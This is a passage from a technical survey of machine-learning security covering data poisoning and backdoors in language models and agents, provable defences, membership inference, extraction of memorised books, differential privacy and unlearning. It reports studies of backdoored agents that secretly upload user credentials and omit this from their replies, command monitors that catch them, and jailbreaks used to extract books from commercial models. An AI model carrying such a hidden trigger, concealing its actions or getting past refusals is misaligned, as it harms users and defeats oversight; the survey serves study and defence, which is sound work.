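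Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. They trained Llama 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. That is at least 5% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

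"Near-constant" means that the count barely changes with the amount of clean data. It depends on other factors, and in one experiment it varied between 20 and 90 with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

The pattern likely arises because clean data contain no examples of the trigger, so adding more clean data doesn't contradict what the model has learned about it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples.

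Gibberish is convenient to measure because it appears during pre-training and can be tested without further training. It is also among the easiest behaviours to plant, since any nonsensical output counts as success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The largest model in the experiments was also far smaller than frontier models.

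### Harder behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors fade when training continues on clean data. In continued pre-training, the decline was slow and its speed varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in, which they could not explain. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster. For instance, 100 German questions answered in English cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's language switch to under 30%.

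The last result offers limited reassurance, because those examples targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted. Developers train against harmful answers anyway, but they can't write counterexamples to a secret behaviour they haven't thought of. A newly planted backdoor also sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training removed most of these false activations, which would make the backdoor harder to discover.

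Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, running a program of the attacker's choice on the user's machine, through a complete training process. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then turned each into a command-line agent with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. With the file-path trigger, the final success rates rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. With a rare string placed in other material the agent reads, the rates were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

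The 4-billion-parameter agents were as capable as unpoisoned ones, and they almost never produced the command without the trigger. The developer would therefore not have noticed the poisoning from the clean training or the usual capability tests.

This study qualifies the earlier one's finding about how many poisoned documents are enough. A single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, had a success rate of 1.4%. The table compares this result with the others.

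| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pre-training | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pre-training | 250 | Worked at all sizes |
| Souly and colleagues | Language switch | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Success rate passed 80% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden theft of credentials | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Failed |
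| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden theft of credentials | Fine-tuning | From about 1,000 | Often worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's program (rare-string trigger) | Pre-training, then clean training | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Same | Same | About 500,000 | 20.0% in the same run series |

Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments and confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share. Attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were nearly identical.

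The number of poisoned samples an attack needs has therefore stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning, but the figure of 250 has not applied to harder behaviours. The pre-training evidence for agents comes from one corpus size, so it can't show whether the number stays constant as the data grow.

Later training on clean tasks doesn't always weaken a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in one setting, the success rate of a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter agent rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning on clean tasks. In another setting, it rose only from 41% to 44%.

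Findings on model size also conflict. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger. Clean fine-tuning reduced the shift from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in their smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in their largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. Both results may be right, because planting a general preference is quite different from planting a triggered command.

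In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran published attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model, which is another reason for caution about single results. One kind of backdoor that earlier work had reported as almost perfect in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

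### When the supplier is the attacker

An attacker who publishes a model has far more freedom than one who slips documents into its training data. As *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a malicious model builder can poison any share of the training set, even all of it, while many defences have been tested only on poisoned shares of 5% or less. This kind of access matters because almost half of the practitioners in Grosse's survey fine-tuned somebody else's model.

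*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists further ways to compromise a model. An attacker can tamper with a software library used for training, or run the training service that a customer hires. Weights can also change after deployment, for example through bit flips in memory. NIST describes an attack that manipulates only the random numbers used in training, and calls robustness to supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

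Pallakonda and colleagues acted as the malicious publisher. Their fine-tuned agents did the requested work and, once the chosen year arrived, also sent out the user's credentials. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and under standard settings the agents' replies never mentioned it. The original model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when the same action was placed in its history. The poisoned agents learned not to mention the theft without any explicit reward for doing so, because the replies in their training examples left it out. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models scored about the same as the original.

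A digital signature on the weights would not help here. It can show that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher is honest.

### Filtering data and recording where they came from

Developers already filter web text heavily, though mostly for quality. Graf and colleagues estimated how much hostile text would get through if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of web pages. They simulated this on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

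$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. This is a lot of work for one person but feasible for an automated campaign. The estimate covers one open filtering pipeline, and real sites may block automated comments.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their natural comments left in place. This suggests they were mostly discarding poor pages rather than detecting poison. Advertisements never reached the training text because the crawler stores pages before the advertisements load.

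Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. The rewriting removed the poison signal from nonsense triggers, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

If an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the corpus is, a filter that catches 99% of them makes the attacker post 100 times as many. That may be enough to deter a vandal, but probably not a government. Poison written as ordinary prose is also hard to filter, and in experiments by Hu and colleagues it worked much better than poison that imitated conversations with an agent.

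Provenance records document where each training example came from. NIST recommends them as a defense against targeted poisoning but gives no measurements of how much poisoning they prevent. A record can show which hospital supplied a scan, but not that the scan has not been tampered with. Knowing the hospital helps the developer trace an attack afterwards, remove that hospital's scans and retrain the model. Knowing the source is much less useful for anonymous web comments. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of the same page over time.

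### Scanning a finished model

Scanners for image classifiers look for training images that form an unusual cluster inside the network, or try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. Another method trains a separate classifier to recognise backdoored models, which requires thousands of example models. Most of these methods assume the trigger is a fixed visual pattern, and NIST notes that some of them failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

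Pallakonda and colleagues compared four ways to detect their poisoned agent. Alignment benchmarks did not separate poisoned models from clean ones. Sampling the model's answers with unusually high randomness exposed the hidden behaviour, but this requires access to the weights. Comparing the weights with those of a clean model also worked, if the defender could train that clean model with the same recipe.

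The fourth method checks each command before it runs, without inspecting the model. A small classifier caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. When a language model reviewed the most serious alarms in context, false alarms fell to 1.73% and detection stayed at 100%. However, all the malicious commands were the same, so the result shows only that the monitor catches that command consistently.

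Checking actions works the same way whether the bad instruction came from a poisoned document or a malicious letter. It would not help with the clinic's scan reader, which outputs only a label and a score, because a wrong "clear" looks the same as a right one.

### A certificate by voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a provable defence. The developer divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, assigning each record by a fixed rule that depends only on that record, and trains one model on each part. All $k$ models then vote on how to classify each input.

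Inserting a record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe against

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 150 votes to 70, an attacker who inserts 39 records can at best bring the count to 111 against 109. A fortieth would produce a tie. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

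*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not affect a model trained on clean data. This condition matters because a pattern that fools such a model is an adversarial example.

The price is accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
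|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, using more models weakened the guarantee because each had too little data to vote reliably. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 models, the defence tolerated 392 changed labels at 89.02% accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the general guarantee by assigning each record to several models in a planned way.

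For large language models, the parts would be too small. The certificate can never exceed $k/2$, so tolerating 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models, and with only 500 they would have to agree almost unanimously. The largest model in the Souly experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split 500 ways, that gives each model 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which would write very poor text. The system would also have to run all 500 models to generate each token.

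This defence becomes more promising as datasets grow if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. The number of models can then stay at 500, so each trains on more data, whereas it would have to grow with the dataset if attackers needed a fixed percentage. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens would give each model 44 billion, enough to train about 2.2 billion parameters. That is still far smaller than frontier models, and an attacker could insert more than the 250 documents that sufficed in one experiment.

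The certificate is also very pessimistic because it assumes that a single bad document can corrupt a model. If corrupting each model took about 250 documents, an attacker would need about 63,000 to corrupt a majority of the 500 models. Even with ten models, the attacker would need about 1,500, compared with 250 for a single model. These are rough estimates, not guarantees, and they assume that the figure of 250 also holds for models trained on such small parts of the data.

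*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do fundamentally better than voting. It conjectures that if a task needs at least $n$ clean examples, even the best defence trained on $N$ examples tolerates a number of poisoned ones proportional to $N/n$. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. The limit grows with the size of the dataset, but the tolerance that Souly and colleagues measured in ordinary training did not, so in principle there is a lot of room for safer training methods.

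### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. Their first theorem concerns a tester who can only query the model. For any classifier $f$, the trainer can build a backdoored version $f'$ such that, for every efficient tester,

$$\Pr[\text{the tester finds an } x \text{ with } f'(x) \ne f(x)] \approx 0$$

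The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. The trainer can sign any input by altering it slightly. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the changed answer, and seeing a few triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

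In the second theorem, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The theorem covers random Fourier features, a simple learning method that passes the data through randomly chosen functions and trains only a linear classifier on the results. The malicious trainer draws the random functions from a secretly structured distribution and does everything else honestly. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer.

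Both theorems rest on unproven assumptions, which differ in strength. Secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one-way functions did not exist, most modern cryptography would fail too. The result on random Fourier features needs a more specific assumption, that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. This problem is related to the lattice problems behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so a fast algorithm for those problems could undermine the theorem. The result for networks with a hidden layer assumes that it is hard to find a sparse hidden pattern in noisy data.

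These results also limit what a buyer can learn about robustness. A backdoored classifier can look exactly like a robust one in every test, even though its trainer can produce an adversarial example for any input. But the first theorem doesn't rule out finding the signature check by reading the weights, and the second applies to models far simpler than a modern language model. Both theorems assume an attacker who controls the training itself, unlike the hospital selling scans.

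A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 how to do this when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. In the simplest case, the true function is linear and the model is right on most random inputs. Instead of asking the model about a suspicious input $x$, the user picks a random $r$ and computes

$$f(x+r) - f(r)$$

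For a linear function, this equals $f(x)$. Each of the two queries looks random by itself, so the trigger in $x$ doesn't reach the model intact. If the model errs on 1% of random inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of $r$ makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to find out whether the model has a backdoor.

The idea also extends to polynomials and to functions that a few simple wave patterns describe well. No such structure is known for tasks like reading chest scans or answering questions, so a buyer who distrusts the trainer can't yet rely on this kind of proof for them.

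## What a model reveals about its training data

A model retains information about its training data even when nobody has tampered with the model or the data. A clinic's customer who can only send scans to a model and read its scores may still learn whether a particular person's scan was in the training data. A language model's user may learn far more, because these models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text.

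### Five kinds of leak

The table starts with the leak that reveals least about any single record.

| Leak | What the attacker learns | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Property inference | A fact about the training set as a whole | The share of scans that came from smokers |
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training set | Whether a neighbour's scan was used |
| Attribute inference | A missing detail of a record that the attacker partly knows | The neighbour's age |
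| Reconstruction | An approximate copy of a record | A recognisable version of the scan |
| Training data extraction | Passages or records, exactly or almost exactly | The text of a referral letter |

The order is only a rough guide to harm. If every scan in the training set came from a lung cancer patient, learning that a person's scan was included reveals their diagnosis. Property and attribute inference reveal different information from membership inference, although *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (Oualha, 2025) treats them as kinds of it. Knowing that 30% of the scans came from smokers, for example, doesn't reveal whose scans they were.

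The privacy leak from attribute inference is easy to exaggerate because a good model can often predict a disease in people outside its training set, as it was built to do. Only the extra accuracy on people in the training set counts as a leak of their data.

### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi et al., 2025) sets out the game for fine-tuned models. The challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or one from the same source that was not in the training set. The attacker queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the training set. An attacker who learns nothing from the model wins half the time.

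The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model's loss on it is low. It makes many mistakes because some records, such as a textbook picture of a healthy lung, get a low loss whether or not the developer trained on them.

The strongest attacks correct for this with a likelihood-ratio test. Carlini and colleagues introduced the best-known version, LiRA, in 2022. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that some have seen the record $x$ and some have not. Their losses on $x$ form two distributions, and the attacker checks which one fits the target model's loss $\ell$ better:

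$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ was in the training set})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ was not})}$$

Suppose the reference models trained without an unusual scan have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and those trained with it average 1.4. In both groups, the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the target model's loss is 1.4, the ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which is fairly good evidence of membership. For the healthy lung, the two averages would be almost the same, so the ratio would be close to 1.

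By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the loss catches more members than the likelihood-ratio test at the same rate of false alarms. This guarantee requires the attacker to know exactly how the loss is distributed for members and for non-members. Real attackers have to estimate both distributions, and training enough reference models to do this well takes a lot of compute.

### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

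An attack that is right 60% of the time on every record, tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, can't establish whether a particular person's data was used in training. Another attack, tested on the same mix, might identify 1% of the members with certainty and call everyone else a non-member. Its average accuracy would be only 50.5%, but it would reveal more about those members than the first attack reveals about anyone.

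Researchers report a membership inference attack's true-positive rate, the share of members it correctly flags, at a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. False positives matter more when members are rare. If an attacker tests 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training set, an attack with a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 38 members and 990 non-members, so fewer than 4% of the people it flags are members. With the same true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it flags 38 members and about 10 non-members, so about 79% are members.

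Many papers also give the AUC, which is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it can be well above 0.5 even when an attack is useless at low false-positive rates.

### Results that measured the wrong thing

The membership inference game only works if member and non-member records come from the same source. Researchers who study a commercial language model seldom have such records because they don't know what the developer trained on, so many have sorted records by date instead. The WikiMIA benchmark took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after January 2023 as non-members. Attacks on benchmarks of this kind reached AUCs of about 0.8.

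But articles written six years apart also differ in subject and wording. Das and colleagues tested this with a classifier that only counted words and had no access to the language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate, according to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and easily beat the best published attack. An attack that does well on such a benchmark may only be distinguishing old articles from new ones.

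Cleaning the data can also introduce differences between training text and held-out text. Some researchers took text that the developer had held back from training and removed anything that overlapped with the training set. The training set had been cleaned differently, so the two groups no longer matched, and on some splits a word-counting classifier told them apart with an AUC of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using open models whose developers publish the order of the training data. They took a model saved partway through training and used the text it had already processed as members and the text still to come as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the order, both groups came from the same source. Word-counting and similar classifiers fell to chance performance, as did six published attacks, which had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million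 to 2.8 billion parameters.

None of the six attacks used reference models trained for the purpose, so the result doesn't show whether language models leak little about membership or the attacks were weak.

### What the strongest attacks achieve

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, answered much of this question by training more than 4,000 reference models. These had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and the largest were each trained on over 20 billion tokens. Each main attack used 128 of them. The likelihood-ratio test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 whenever they trained the target model in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to its size.

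Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The attack's AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 at 85 million parameters and 0.553 at 1 billion. Repeating the training data mattered more than model size. Against a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data, and 0.744 when the model was instead trained with two passes over half the data. The attack also did better on longer texts and on texts processed late in training.

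The newest measurement comes much closer to real practice. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the official pre-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. The institute's released model, trained on the same data in the same order but without these documents, served as a nearly perfect reference.

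For documents that appeared once in the training data, comparing the model with a reference model gave an AUC of 0.767, but the attack identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%. Attacks without a reference model performed close to chance.

One reason is that training on a document once has a very small effect, making each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on became about 4% more likely, because the inserted documents included many other scientific papers. An attacker who sees a small rise in a paper's likelihood therefore can't easily tell whether the developer trained on that paper or on others like it.

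Evidence from many documents can be combined. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher with hundreds of articles is therefore much better placed to detect the use of its data than a patient with one record. But the publisher also needs similar articles that the developer certainly did not use, and a close reference model. When the reference was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, the test needed 87 pairs.

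Documents repeated in the training data are easier to detect. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, and the attack began to detect most members of the training set somewhere between four and eight exposures. After the model was later trained as a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

Fine-tuned models leak more about their training data than pretrained models do, because developers often make several passes over a small dataset. Lu and colleagues' membership inference attack reached an AUC of 0.942 on a model fine-tuned on medical conversations, without training any reference models. On a dataset of news summaries, it identified 51.8% of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 1%. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records has more reason to worry than someone whose blog post is one of billions of pages in a pretraining dataset.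 The attack needs the model's probability for each token, which some services don't return.

The meaning of "member" is not always clear for web-scale training data. Rando and colleagues give the example of a model that can summarise the plot of *Harry Potter*, which it could have learned from reviews and Wikipedia. A paragraph may also appear in a hundred slightly different copies. If the developer removes one copy, that version is no longer a member by the strict definition, but the model may still have memorised the paragraph.

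### Memorised books in open models

Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a particular piece of training data, and extraction means that the model outputs it. Models never output some of the text they memorise. Researchers usually test for extraction by giving the model the first half of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the second half exactly.

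*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculated the probability that a model, given the first half of a passage, would produce the correct second half. It tested 14 open models on overlapping passages throughout 200 books. Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 90.89% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43.26%. The model could generate almost the entire book from only its first few words.

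An average hides such cases. The same model had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contained these books. Its coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, was 0.38%. Popular books are probably memorised more because quotations and copies of them appear in many places on the web.

A match between a model's output and its training data is evidence of memorisation only if the model could not have produced the text by ordinary prediction. Almost any language model can finish a common phrase. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 written afterwards. When the model had to produce 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the older passages right and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.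 With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one passage that had an older source.

Researchers currently disagree about how long a match must be to count as memorization. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the paper counted matches of only five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The models had also received detailed plot summaries and produced roughly 100 times as much text as each book contains, so many five-word matches would occur by chance.

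Cooper's objection to the paper's headline figure seems right. Cooper accepts that the paper contains real extractions of hundreds of words, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorised text. Cooper also co-wrote the book studies described here, so much of the evidence on both sides of this question comes from one group of researchers.

Memorised text can be practically impossible to extract. In the 2026 work on first principles, the researchers compared books in Llama's training data with later books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorised if the model assigned it a higher probability than any passage in the later book. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But some of these passages had probabilities as low as $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts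 per second, generating one of them would take about seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

The larger number matters if a court asks whether the weights contain a copy of the book, but a person whose letters were in the training data would care more about the smaller one.

### Memorised books in commercial models

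Commercial models add refusals and output filters, which might stop them from reproducing memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, and gave the models almost none of the book's text.

| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of generating the text |
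|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | about $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | about $2.40 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | about $8.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | about $1.40 |

These percentages can't rank the models, because the settings differed between models and the researchers did not try to extract as much as possible from each one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which doesn't show that the rest was missing from its weights. Most experiments on a dozen other books recovered 10% or less. The experiments recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained.

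Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. All four models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current safeguards work. They do show that refusals and filters had hidden memorisation without removing it.

Hayes and colleagues found no link between how vulnerable a record is to membership inference and how easy it is to extract. Of the 1,000 records that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. To have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of those, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts. A developer who tests only for extraction can therefore miss membership leaks.

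### What a shared gradient gives away

In federated learning, a client's update can reveal more about its records than the finished model does. The reason is visible in a single neuron that computes $\sigma(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$, where $b$ is an extra adjustable number called the bias. If a client trains on one record $x$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = s\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = s$$

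with the same factor $s$ in both. Dividing the first by the second gives $x_i$. As long as $s$ isn't zero, anyone who sees the gradient can read off the whole record.

Such a simple division doesn't work for deeper networks or batches of several records. The attacker can instead search for data that would have produced the same gradient. According to Oualha, the search starts from random dummy data and adjusts them until their gradient matches the real one, at which point the dummy data look like the original records. Zhu, Liu and Han demonstrated this in 2019 on images and short texts.

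The attack gets harder as an update mixes more records and more training steps, because many datasets then fit the same update. Cryptography can also hide individual updates from the server and reveal only their sum. This protects a client in a large group much better than it protects two hospitals training together, since each hospital can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. Neither measure puts a limit on what the sum reveals.

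### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding randomness to training. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the idea in 2006. Let $M(S)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from the dataset $S$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible models,

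$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in O] + \delta$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the odds of any result. It is unrelated to the perturbation budget, though researchers use the same letter for both. The parameter $\delta$ allows for rare failures of this limit, and it must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one random record in full could satisfy the privacy definition.

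The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let $S$ contain the record in question and let $S'$ lack it. Choose $O$ to be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

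At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and with negligible $\delta$, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$ limits the attacker to identifying about 0.74% of members. With $\varepsilon = 4$, the limit rises to about 5.5%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound is almost 300%, so it doesn't constrain the attacker. Applying the definition to the attacker's "non-member" answers gives a second bound, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ it still allows a true-positive rate of 99.97%.

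These bounds hold for every possible attack, including one by an attacker who knows every other training record. Real attackers know less, as the modest success of attacks on models without such protection shows. A model trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 may therefore resist every known attack, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each scan is a record and a patient has four scans in the training set, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per scan becomes an $\varepsilon$ of 8 for the patient. In federated learning, the developer can avoid this problem by treating all of a client's data as a single record.

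Differential privacy doesn't hide general facts. If a model learns from thousands of patients that smoking damages lungs, an insurer can apply that fact to a smoker who was never in the data. This results from the research and would have happened even if any one patient's record had been left out.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to train a neural network this way, with two changes to gradient descent. For each record in a batch of $B$, the program computes a separate gradient $g_i$. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, the program shrinks it to that length. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and takes a step:

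$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

Clipping keeps any one record from changing the sum by more than $C$. The noise $z$ is large enough, relative to $C$, to make it hard to tell whether any one record was included. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer keeps a running total of the privacy loss and stops training when it reaches the chosen $\varepsilon$.

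The noise added for privacy doesn't grow with the batch, so it matters less in larger batches. Private training therefore needs large batches, which take a lot of compute, and the model still loses accuracy. In 2022 De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a privacy $\varepsilon$ of 8 and no outside data, while similar networks exceed 95% without privacy. Accuracy tends to drop most on unusual records, because they have the largest gradients and few similar records to help outweigh the noise.

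As of late 2025, the largest language model openly trained from scratch with differential privacy was Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. Its privacy guarantee, $\varepsilon = 2$, applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences gets much less protection. Google found no detectable memorisation in the model and judged its quality roughly equal to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

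Developers can get better results by pre-training normally on public data and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. This suits a hospital with an open model and private records, and it protects the fine-tuning data, which leak most easily. It does not protect people whose personal details were in the public data.

### Unlearning

Sometimes a developer has to remove data after training, for example because a patient withdraws consent or a court orders it. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The goal of unlearning is to produce a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the data.

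The reliable way to make a model forget a record is to delete the record and train again from scratch, which can take months for a large language model. A method called SISA reduces the work by training separate models on separate parts of the data, as the voting defence against poisoning does. To forget a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from a copy saved before the model trained on that record. Like the voting defence, SISA loses accuracy because each model learns from less data.

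Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Some estimate how much the record influenced each weight and subtract that amount. Others train the model on wrong answers to questions about the unwanted material. Oualha also lists a method that stores every update during training and later reverses those that involved the record, and classes it as exact. But later updates started from weights the record had already changed, so reversing only the record's own updates doesn't give the model that would have existed without it.

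To check an approximate method properly, a developer would have to compare the result with a model retrained without the data. Anyone who can afford that model has no need for the approximation. The cheaper checks are weak:

- Membership inference often can't find a single record even before unlearning. An attack that catches 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate would miss most records whether or not unlearning had worked.
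- Asking the model for the removed text shows only that one way of asking fails. Rando and colleagues point to studies in which models could no longer produce some information that was still in their weights.
- If the weights are public, the test also has to allow for attackers who fine-tune the model to bring the information back, and nobody can try every kind of fine-tuning.

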